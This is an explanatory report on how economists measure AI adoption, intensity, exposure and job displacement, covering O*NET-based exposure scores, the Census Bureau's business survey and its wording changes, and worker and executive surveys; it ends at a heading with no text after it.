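# Measuring AI's real-world use from restricted administrative and platform data

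## What is being measured, and who holds the records

Economists who study how artificial intelligence affects work want to know who uses it, what they use it for, and whether it eliminates jobs. Much of the best evidence comes from two kinds of confidential records. Administrative data are records created to run something, such as a payroll or tax system, that researchers later reuse. Platform usage data, or usage logs, are an AI company's records of what people ask its products to do. Researchers use surveys to fill some of the gaps.

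*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) collects estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9% to 78%. The low figure comes from a Census Bureau question about the use of AI in producing goods and services. The high figure comes from a survey of senior executives that counted any AI-related technology, including robots and autonomous vehicles. Both could be accurate, since they measure different things.

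### Four quantities

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption is whether a firm or worker uses AI at all. Intensity is how much they use it, in hours, messages, dollars or tokens (the fragments of text AI companies count to meter use), and is considered alongside which tasks they use it for. Displacement occurs when AI reduces demand for human work, through layoffs, fewer hires, fewer hours or lower pay.

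Adopting AI does not imply using it heavily, and neither implies displacing workers. An office counts as an adopter whether one manager drafts letters with a chatbot or software handles the whole inbox. A firm that uses AI heavily may keep every employee and serve more customers. Displacement can also reach a firm that uses no AI. For example, a call-center contractor loses work when its client buys a chatbot and cancels the contract.

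### Tasks, occupations and exposure scores

Any measure of exposure needs a list of what people do at work. The usual one is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* reports over 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements in the database. The profiles align with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the federal system of codes for jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024) lists four levels in the SOC: 867 detailed occupations, 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups.

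Customer service representatives, for instance, have the code 43-4051, where 43 stands for office and administrative support. O\*NET OnLine puts their number at 2,814,000 in 2024 and lists 13 tasks for them, such as keeping records of customer interactions and resolving billing complaints. The evidence behind such lists is sometimes limited. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that an occupation's profile is based on an average of 71 observations and some of the data date from 2006.

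Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the most widely used exposure scores on this list. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish a task in half the time or less at equal quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both applied the test. A task earned the label E1 if the model alone would be enough, E2 if the saving would require additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would achieve it. The shares of an occupation's tasks with each label give three scores:

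- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and raters label three of them E1, four E2 and three E0. Its α is 0.3, its β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and its ζ is 0.7. Across real occupations, α, β and ζ averaged 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46 based on the human ratings. Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

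These scores don't show whether AI would help workers or replace them, as Eloundou and colleagues stated in their definition. They also don't measure adoption. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) objected that exposure measures capture technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast people adopt the technology.

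The half weight on E2 is a convention, and the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's 2023 labels to count the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. They found 36.2 million at the usual half weight, 5.5 million with no credit for the additional software, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much unrealized potential should count today.

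Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, gave the same tasks and rubric to three newer models and got average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. Yet the 2023 scores are still widely used. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced them through a series of later policy studies, including some about Denmark and Britain. For those, researchers first had to translate the American occupation codes.

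The ranking of occupations by exposure is more stable than the scores themselves. Mouchel and colleagues built their own index with seven newer models. At the half weight, its ranking correlates at about 0.9 with the 2023 ranking, although individual occupations can shift a lot (court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21). Exposure scores are therefore better for sorting occupations into more and less exposed groups than for counting the workers AI threatens.

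*Labor market impacts* narrowed the idea using Anthropic's records from its Claude models. Its "observed exposure" score counts a feasible task only if the task also appears often enough in work-related Claude use. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are feasible for language models according to the 2023 scores, while Claude use covered 33%. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies is rated fully exposed in the 2023 scores, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Customer service representatives ranked second among all occupations on observed exposure.

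### One firm's paper trail

Larkfield, a hypothetical customer-support firm, has 200 agents who answer questions for online shops. In January it buys a tool that drafts replies and settles simple refund requests by itself. Larkfield lays nobody off, but it stops replacing people who leave, and a year later it has 170 agents.

If Larkfield is in the sample of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau's biweekly survey of employers, a manager may tick "yes" to a question about using AI. That answer records little beyond adoption, because Larkfield would give the same "yes" if one supervisor had used a chatbot to write a staff notice.

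Larkfield pays for the tool monthly with a company card. If the card comes from Ramp, an expense-management firm that publishes an index of AI purchases, Ramp has a record of adoption and of intensity in dollars. The record does not show which tasks the tool performs, and it does not cover agents who paste difficult emails into free chatbots.

The tool sends each customer message to an AI company's model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The AI company's usage logs then hold the most detailed evidence of how intensively AI is used and for which tasks, including the wording of a refund dispute. Automated systems such as Anthropic's Clio can sort that text into O\*NET tasks without people reading it. But the account belongs to the tool's vendor, so the AI company may never learn Larkfield's name or how many agents it employs.

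Larkfield's payroll processor, a company such as ADP, has each agent's job title, age and pay. Its records show the staff shrinking from 200 to 170 but contain nothing about the tool.

Larkfield also reports every employee's earnings to its state's unemployment insurance agency each quarter. The state passes these wage records to the Census Bureau, whose Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program links workers to employers over time. Researchers can use it to follow a former agent through a period without work and into the next job. But as Beech points out, LEHD records the employer's industry and not the worker's occupation, so researchers can't use it to tell a departing agent from a departing accountant. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives annual earnings for both employees and independent contractors, which would matter if Larkfield had moved some agents onto freelance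 terms. Because Larkfield shrank by attrition, it never had to file the advance notice that larger employers must file before a mass layoff.

None of these records contain exposure, which a researcher can calculate from the O\*NET task list without any data from Larkfield. They don't directly show displacement either. The payroll and wage records show 30 fewer agents, but losing a client could also have caused that drop.

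### Separating AI from everything else

To get from a fall in headcount to an estimate of displacement, economists need a guess at what would have happened without AI. The commonest method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Suppose a group of support firms buys AI tools and a similar group does not:

| | Agents before | Agents after | Change |
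|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that bought AI tools | 10,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| Firms that did not | 10,000 | 9,600 | −400 |

The estimate is −1,000 − (−400) = −600. The firms with AI lost 1,000 agents but, judging by the other group, they would have lost 400 anyway. The method therefore attributes the loss of 600 jobs, or 6% of the original staff, to AI.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. They might not have, because exposed occupations may also differ in how far employers over-hired during the pandemic, in their suitability for remote work, and in their dependence on tariffs or immigrant labor, according to a review of recent research by Brookings, an American think tank. Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but a new shock that hits only one group can still be mistaken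 for an effect of AI. The method also misses any loss that both groups share equally.

Researchers can rarely sort firms by whether they use AI, so they sort occupations by exposure to it. Anthropic, for example, compared unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with unemployment among the 30% of workers whose occupations had no observed exposure. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic could not distinguish the change from zero. The two groups were very different to begin with, as the exposed workers earned 47% more on average.

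Using exposure in place of adoption also dilutes the estimate. If only a fifth of support agents work at firms with AI tools, and those firms cut 6% of their agents because of AI, the loss across the occupation is 1.2%, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. The estimate also depends on which model the exposure scores come from. When Yin and colleagues ran a difference-in-differences analysis with scores from different models, the size of the effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive.

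### The sources side by side

The table combines Beech's and Goldschlag's inventories of the American sources. The two inventories differ on the delay for the LEHD wage records, which Beech puts at four to six months and Goldschlag at about nine months.

| Source and holder | Unit observed | Population covered | Delay | What is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firm | Sample of 1.2 million employer businesses, of which 10–15% respond | Under a month | Amount of use; individual workers |
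| Annual Business Survey (Census Bureau) | Firm | 300,000 to 850,000 employer businesses | About two years | Years without AI questions; individual workers |
| Current Population Survey (Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Person | More than 65,000 households | Monthly release | AI use; small groups, such as young programmers |
| Usage logs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft) | Conversation or request | Users of that company's products | Company decides | Headcount and pay; use of rival products |
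| Business spending (Ramp) | Payment by a firm | Ramp's business customers | Company decides | Tasks; free tools; firms that use other providers |
| Payroll (ADP) | Worker in a job | Employees of ADP's clients | Company decides | AI use; everyone else's employees |
| Wage records and LEHD (states and Census Bureau) | Worker matched to employer | Employees in state unemployment insurance records | 4 to 9 months | AI use; occupation; independent contractors |
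| Tax data (IRS) | Person's annual earnings | Employees and contractors with tax filings | 1 to 2 years | AI use; changes within the year |

The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that records of AI use rarely include data on jobs, and vice versa. Even when one agency holds both, they may be kept separate. According to Beech, the Census Bureau has both surveys of firms' AI use and LEHD records of who works for those firms, but the two are not linked.

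For now, researchers usually link employment data to AI use by occupation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) does this and finds that employment trends are correlated with use that automates tasks but not with use that assists the worker. This method gives Larkfield's agents the same AI-use score as agents at a rival that never bought a tool. It also depends on how detailed AI companies' published figures are. According to *Who Uses AI* (2026), Anthropic's public data cover detailed SOC occupations, while OpenAI's public ChatGPT data cover only the major groups, which combine customer service representatives with all other office and administrative staff.

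Goldschlag proposes joining the records firm by firm. The Census Bureau would link its AI survey answers to the LEHD records and match lists of businesses that buy AI services to its own files under its confidentiality rules. That would put Larkfield's tool and its shrinking staff in one dataset for the first time, but it would not supply the comparison group. In earlier Census surveys, the firms that used AI tended to be large or young, and more productive and higher-paying than other firms. Such firms might well have hired differently even without the software.

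## The Census Bureau's business survey and the effect of its wording

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), whose answers Goldschlag proposes to link to job records, is the main official source on how many American businesses use AI. The Census Bureau has asked about AI in the survey since September 2023. Between September and November 2025, the share of businesses nationwide that reported using AI rose from about 10% to about 17%, almost entirely because the Bureau had changed the question.

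### How the survey works

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year from its register of American employers. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the exclusions, among them farms, railroads, religious organizations, private households and government bodies. The Bureau selects the same percentage of businesses in nearly every combination of state and industry. It took the sample for July 2025 to July 2026 from the 2023 register, so a company founded in 2024 could not be in it. Young firms are more likely than most to use AI, so this lag probably lowers the measured rate a little.

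The Bureau divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets an invitation every twelve weeks for a year. The first invitation comes by letter or email and the rest by email only. Businesses answer online. Answering is voluntary and takes about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, counted about 20,000 responses per two-week wave at the end of 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses contacted.

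The two core questions about AI are whether the business used it in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use it in the next six months. Respondents can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". Allen found that in late 2025, 10–11% answered "do not know" about current use. The Bureau keeps those answers in the denominator. If 18% of businesses answer "yes" and 10% answer "do not know", the true share using AI could be from 18% to 28%, even if everyone else answered correctly.

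Consecutive waves cover different businesses, which makes the series jumpy. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national rate falling from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later. But the businesses in the later wave had last answered in November, when the rate was 17.3%, so their reported use had barely changed. Analysts therefore usually average four or six waves.

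To correct for nonresponse, the Bureau gives more weight to answers from groups of businesses that responded at lower rates. It adjusts once by state and number of employees, and again by industry and number of employees. If it contacts 1,000 small firms and 100 answer, each answer counts for ten firms. This works well if the other 900 resemble the 100.

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) would overstate AI use if firms that use AI were more likely to respond. If 100 of 1,000 firms in the same state, industry and size class use AI, and 20 of them respond along with 80 of the 900 non-users, the survey would show 20% of firms using AI instead of 10%. Weights for state, industry and size can't correct this error, because the firms are alike in all three. Nobody has measured the size or direction of this error in BTOS, and the Bureau's published standard errors don't include it.

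Sampling error is a smaller worry, at least for the national rate. A simple random sample of 20,000 businesses would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way at 90% confidence.

### From "goods or services" to "any of its business functions"

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" As Allen explains, the Bureau deliberately worded the question narrowly to capture significant use of AI. The question was not meant to count an office where someone drafted emails with a chatbot.

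Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's findings from interviews with respondents, which showed that the question also missed important uses of AI. Some managers didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they thought the question didn't apply to them. Others answered "no" and then mentioned using AI in hiring, accounting or project management.

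On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced the phrase about goods and services with "in any of its business functions". It made the change just after a federal government shutdown in which it lost three waves of data. The figures below come from Kent Applied, except the two for the original wording, which Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*.

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Businesses using AI |
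|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| June 28, 2026 | Any business function | 21.7% |
| October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| October 18, 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |
| November 1, 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

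Growth explains very little of the jump in November 2025. According to Allen, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September. At that pace, it would have risen by about 0.6 of a point in the eight weeks between the last wave with the old wording and the first wave with the new wording. The change in wording accounts for most of the remaining seven points.

The jump varied by industry. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%. This may be because a law firm that used AI to draft work for clients could already answer "yes" to the old question, while a furniture maker that used AI only for its catalog could not.

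### The European comparison

Researchers had some idea of how much the old question missed before the Bureau changed it, because European governments ask about AI more broadly. In the survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates across 32 countries, businesses see a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them and for what purposes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) finds that, on average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. Among AI-using firms in the European Union, 35% use it for marketing and sales and 21% for production processes.

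The economists at the St. Louis Fed then applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. Under the European pattern, about 34% would then be using it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked about use in any business function, only 17% answered "yes". The projection rises to 45%, widening the gap, if it starts from the 10% of firms that reported using AI under the old question by October.

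The new wording less than doubled the American rate, while the European pattern implied a much larger increase. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that the list of technologies is part of the reason. A manager who answers "no" to a general question about AI may recognize speech recognition or image recognition on a list. The economists ruled out the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees as an explanation, because dropping those firms from the American figures makes little difference.

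The factor of five also may not apply to the United States. The American phrase "producing goods or services" covers much of what a consultancy or an insurer does, while the European phrase "production processes" sounds more like factory work. If American firms read their question more broadly than European firms read theirs, the old American rate already included some of the wider uses. The comparison is good evidence that the narrow question missed a lot of AI use, but it doesn't show that the true American rate was 34%.

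### Growth since the change, and another new wording

From November 2025 to early October 2026, the Bureau kept asking about AI in any business function, and the share of businesses answering "yes" rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. This 7.3-point increase is about as large as the jump from the change of wording, but it took eleven months and reflects real growth in "yes" answers.

In a July 2026 working paper that TechInformed summarized, the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Early forecasts were less accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%.

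The wording changed again in October 2026 because President Trump had ordered federal agencies on September 29 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since October 19 the Bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as quoted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

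The rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first wave with the new wording, a drop within the sampling margin, and was 25.0% in the next wave. The panel that received the new wording first had last answered twelve weeks earlier, when the rate was 21.8%. The 2.4-point rise since then is in line with the growth just before the wording changed.

The new name may still affect unsure respondents. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), the share answering "do not know" has reached 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name is the cause. The question's examples have also changed since November 2025. They used to include "machine learning" and "natural language processing", and now include generative tools for marketing and coding. Familiar examples could raise the reported rate of AI use while the unfamiliar name lowers it, and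 the overall rate would not show either effect separately.

### Which businesses use AI

Use rises with size among firms with ten or more employees. Willison averaged the last six waves before the October renaming:

| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The rate for the largest group had been around 30% in February. In 2025, news outlets had reported a decline. Gizmodo, for example, wrote that AI use at large companies had fallen from 14% to 12% since June. Those figures came from the old question and a small number of responses. Businesses with 250 or more employees gave only roughly 440 responses per wave in late 2025, about 2% of the total. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample in mid-July, so the two percentages partly describe different companies.

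Differences between industries are larger. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use in May was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and media, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Allen found 8% in hotels and restaurants at the end of 2025.

These industry rates leave out businesses that operate in more than one sector, including some of the most important employers. The Bureau counts these businesses in the national total but not in any sector's total, so a retailer that also runs a trucking division does not affect the rate for retail.

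### Counting firms and counting workers

The rates so far give every business the same weight, so a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. An employment-weighted rate weights each business by its number of workers, which gives the share of workers at firms that use AI.

Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with 5 workers each and 10 large firms with 100 workers each. AI use is 15% among the small firms and 40% among the large ones.

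| | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 450 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| Large firms | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 1,450 | 17.5 | 467.5 |

The firm-weighted rate is 17.5 out of 100, or 17.5%. The employment-weighted rate is 467.5 out of 1,450, or 32%. The firms' behavior is the same in both calculations.

The real figures are very close to these. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a special set of AI questions that the Bureau added to BTOS in the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The gap is wide because American employment is concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% and employ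 27%.

The employment-weighted rate is the better measure of how many people work at businesses that use AI, but it does not measure how many people use AI themselves. If one employee of a 5,000-worker hospital uses a chatbot and the hospital answers "yes", all 5,000 workers count toward the rate. Weighting also explains part of the gap between BTOS and the executive survey's 78%, which is employment-weighted too.

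### What adopters do with AI

The special questions, known as the AI supplement, ran from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026, long enough for all six panels to answer. About 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of around 10%. The Census Bureau estimated in its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) that the longer questionnaire would take 20 minutes. It had tested the questions in two rounds of interviews.

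*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of AI-using firms picked three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, which fits the low rates from the old question.

The Bureau also asked whether employees had used AI to help with work tasks. Employees had done so at 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using AI as a business. At some firms, employees evidently use chatbots without the manager counting it as the company's use. But the employee question covers the previous six months and the business question only the previous two weeks, so a firm whose staff tried a chatbot early in the six months and then stopped would also add to the gap.

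Among firms whose employees used generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% used it for writing and editing, the most common task, and 50% for searching for information or technical help. Tabarrok puts the figure for coding at 13%.

#### Tasks

One headline finding is that 66% of AI-using firms use AI only to augment tasks, meaning that it supplements work an employee already does. That share may leave out firms that chose "none of the above" when asked about AI's effects. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* includes national figures for the same question, and 51.5% of AI-using firms chose that answer. Tabarrok reports that AI supplemented an employee's work at 44% of AI-using firms, while Bonney and colleagues put that share at 91%. The two figures agree if the 91% leaves out the "none of the above" firms, because 44%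 is 91% of the remaining 48.5%. If the 66% leaves them out too, firms that only augment tasks are about a third of all AI users, and the largest group is firms that reported none of the listed effects.

AI had taken over a task from an employee at 10.1% of AI-using firms and had replaced existing software or equipment at 16.1%. Of the firms that reported handing over employees' tasks, 71% said only a small number of tasks were involved. The share reporting a large number was 7.1%, up from 2.4% in a supplement two years earlier, as Tabarrok points out. The increase suggests deepening use, though the groups who answered are not quite comparable because the Bureau had revised the question about tasks and widened its definition of an AI user in the meantime.

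#### Headcount

The most direct evidence on displacement in BTOS comes from asking AI-using firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said it had increased employment and 2.6% said it had decreased it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok concludes that the overwhelming majority of firms using AI don't yet see any effect on employment, and adds that weighting by employment gives essentially the same result.

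The large sample and clear answer make widespread AI layoffs by early 2026 unlikely. They are weaker evidence against slower or less visible losses. Larkfield's manager, who laid nobody off but didn't replace leavers, could truthfully tick "no change". A contractor that lost work to its client's chatbot would get the question only if it used AI itself. The answers also don't distinguish a firm that cut one job from a firm that cut a thousand.

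In a regression analysis, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links the few reported decreases in employment to using AI in more business functions and making more operational changes for it, such as retraining staff or redesigning workflows. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to decreases once the analysis accounted for those two factors. These are correlations, and a company already planning to shrink might reorganize and buy AI as part of the same plan. Still, the results suggest that counting adopters is a poor way to find displacement, since 64% of adopters in Tabarrok's figures made no changes to the business in order to use AI.

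### One answer per firm, and the price of a better question

The biweekly series records whether a business uses AI, not how much, so it can't capture increased use by existing adopters, which may be the most important change. If every adopter doubled its use of AI next month, the adoption rate would not change. The supplement fills part of this gap, but the Bureau has run it only twice, about two years apart.

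The Bureau has to weigh any improvement in the question against the loss of a consistent series. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, supported the 2025 change, arguing that back-office work is a huge part of the economy and is where AI is likely to affect productivity first. Kharazian also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting over and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp has an interest in the matter because it publishes a competing measure, the share of businesses in its own data that pay for AI. That share had passed half by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

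The economist's objection matters most for research on jobs, which depends on knowing which industries took up AI early. The old series covers the two years in which chatbots spread through offices, and the new one starts when nearly a fifth of firms had already adopted AI. Researchers can't join the two series by multiplying the old rates by a constant, because the effect of the new wording varied so much between industries. If the Bureau had kept asking half of each panel the old question for a few waves, researchers could have worked out a separate conversion for each industry.

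Even so, the 2025 change was probably worth making, because a consistent series that missed AI in hiring, accounting and marketing would have become less useful every year. The October 2026 renaming risked disrupting the series again without fixing any known problem with the question.

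## What workers and executives can and cannot report

The answer to the Census Bureau's question depends on what one manager knows about a whole business, however well the Bureau words it. Employees who are surveyed know their own habits but may not know what software the company runs in the background. Both groups have trouble estimating AI's effects, such as how many hours it saved or how many jobs it eliminated.

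### Who answers

The main survey of American workers' AI use is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used to ask about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's method. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, invites adults aged 18 to 64 from an online panel of about 15 million people and pays participants. It sets quotas for age, sex, education, income and other traits so each wave of about 5,000 people resembles the population. The economists then weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. They copied many questions from the government's Current Population Survey, which lets them compare results. The two surveys agree closely on hours, earnings and working from home, none of which Qualtrics used to choose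 respondents.

Survey respondents are given a short definition of generative AI and then the core question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering "yes" rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's public database.

People who join online panels may use chatbots more than other people of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for that. ChatGPT use in the RPS closely matched use in a survey that drew home addresses at random and included people without internet access, which is the best evidence that this bias is small. Face-to-face interviews avoid the problem but take longer. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom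 used generative AI for their job. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the figure was about two years old when the paper appeared.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives through existing business panels in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives chose from seven categories: machine learning for data, machine learning for images, text generation, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". Overall, 69% of firms used at least one. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

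To keep out impostors, the Atlanta Fed does not pay members of the American panel, and panel staff verify who they are. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of narrow groups were impostors. The RPS is less vulnerable because it accepts almost any working-age adult, so people have little reason to lie about who they are.

### One person answering for a whole firm

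The Census Bureau doesn't specify who in a business should complete its survey, so the person answering may not know whether the business uses AI. A respondent who wrongly answers "no" to the AI question is harder to detect than one who answers "do not know." Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are better placed to know, which could explain why the rates of AI use in their survey are so much higher.

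German data count against that explanation. The European Union's business survey goes to the person in charge of IT, who ought to know which AI the firm uses, and it also lists technologies. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that this survey found 26% of German firms using AI, compared with 65% according to executives. The European survey took place almost a year earlier, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because the rate reported by executives in Britain rose only from 61% to 71% over most of 2025.

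Weighting explains some of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues describe their figures as shares of firms, but they weight three of the four countries' results by employment, which gives large firms more influence. Allen reports that the American rate falls from 78% to 69% without those weights. Even the 69% is not a share of all American firms, because firms with 250 or more employees gave 27% of the responses but make up 0.9% of firms.

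Executives may also exaggerate. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, whereas a few years ago security worries may have made companies reluctant to admit using it. Firms that volunteer for a central bank's panel may differ from those that don't. Nobody has measured how much exaggeration or self-selection adds to the executives' rate.

### Use the employer did not introduce

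Many workers found their AI tools themselves. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees, independently of their employers, in the second half of 2024. They found that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, while adoption rates in surveys of German firms ranged from 10% to 27%. Only about a third of the users had got their main AI tool from their employer. They make up roughly 21% of all employees, which is within the range of the firm surveys.

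The other two-thirds were not necessarily hiding anything, since a manager may know of such use without counting it as the company's. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, 6.8% of firms reported that employees used AI for work but the business did not, according to a summary by TinyFish, an AI company. Another 2.5% reported the reverse, which could happen if, for example, a chatbot on the firm's website answers customers without any employee using it.

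The same person answered both of the Census Bureau's questions, so the 6.8% are cases the respondent knew about. If an employee uses a chatbot and nobody in management notices, neither answer reflects it. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives already report high adoption. That is reasonable for adoption, since an executive who knows of a single use can answer "yes". But hidden use could still be a large share of employees' total AI use.

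### AI that people do not recognize

Workers can only report AI use they recognize. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. Respondents may not think of reading them as using AI, so the paper treats its adoption rates as a lower bound. An agent at Larkfield, the hypothetical support firm, might see suggested replies in the help-desk software every day and still answer "no" when asked about using AI. This undercount will probably grow as companies add AI to ordinary programs.

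Listing examples helps people recognize AI, but it also broadens what they count as AI. Arntz and colleagues asked about several types of tool, with examples that included the translator DeepL and the voice assistant Siri, which is probably one reason they found 64% of German employees using AI in 2024. Bick and his co-authors asked workers in six European countries a single question about generative AI in early 2026, and no country's rate was above 37%.

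The executives' list has the same effect. By Allen's figures, 54% of American workers were at firms that used language models to generate text, while 78% were at firms that used anything on the list. The 24-point difference comes from firms that reported only other technologies, such as image generation or robots.

### How recently, and how often

Respondents asked only "Do you use AI?" must decide for themselves whether trying a chatbot once last spring counts. When surveys specify a period, the rate depends heavily on the period chosen. In the RPS for November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35% used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% used it daily that week. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), found that half used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few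 times a week, and 13% daily. The two surveys are much closer on daily use than on any use, perhaps because people find a daily habit easier to report than an occasional one.

Estimates of hours are rougher still. Yotzov and colleagues report that executives personally use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They didn't ask for a number of hours. Executives chose one of four ranges, and the researchers assigned a value to each:

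| Weekly use | Share of executives | Assigned hours | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% | 3 | 0.72 |
| More than 5 hours | 7% | 7.5 | 0.53 |

The contributions add up to an average of about 1.5 hours. The average would be 0.6 hours if everyone were at the bottom of their range, and at least 2 hours if everyone were at the top. The estimates for workers also rely on ranges. *Mind the Gap* estimates that Americans spend 5.2% of their working hours using generative AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

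Even a precise answer would depend on memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's records from business customers, lists imperfect recall among the reasons to use such records instead of surveys. OpenAI has an interest in promoting its own data, but the point is fair. Checking people's memories requires survey answers and usage records from the same people. Anthropic has obtained both by linking a survey to Claude usage.

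### How 18%, 41% and 78% can all be correct

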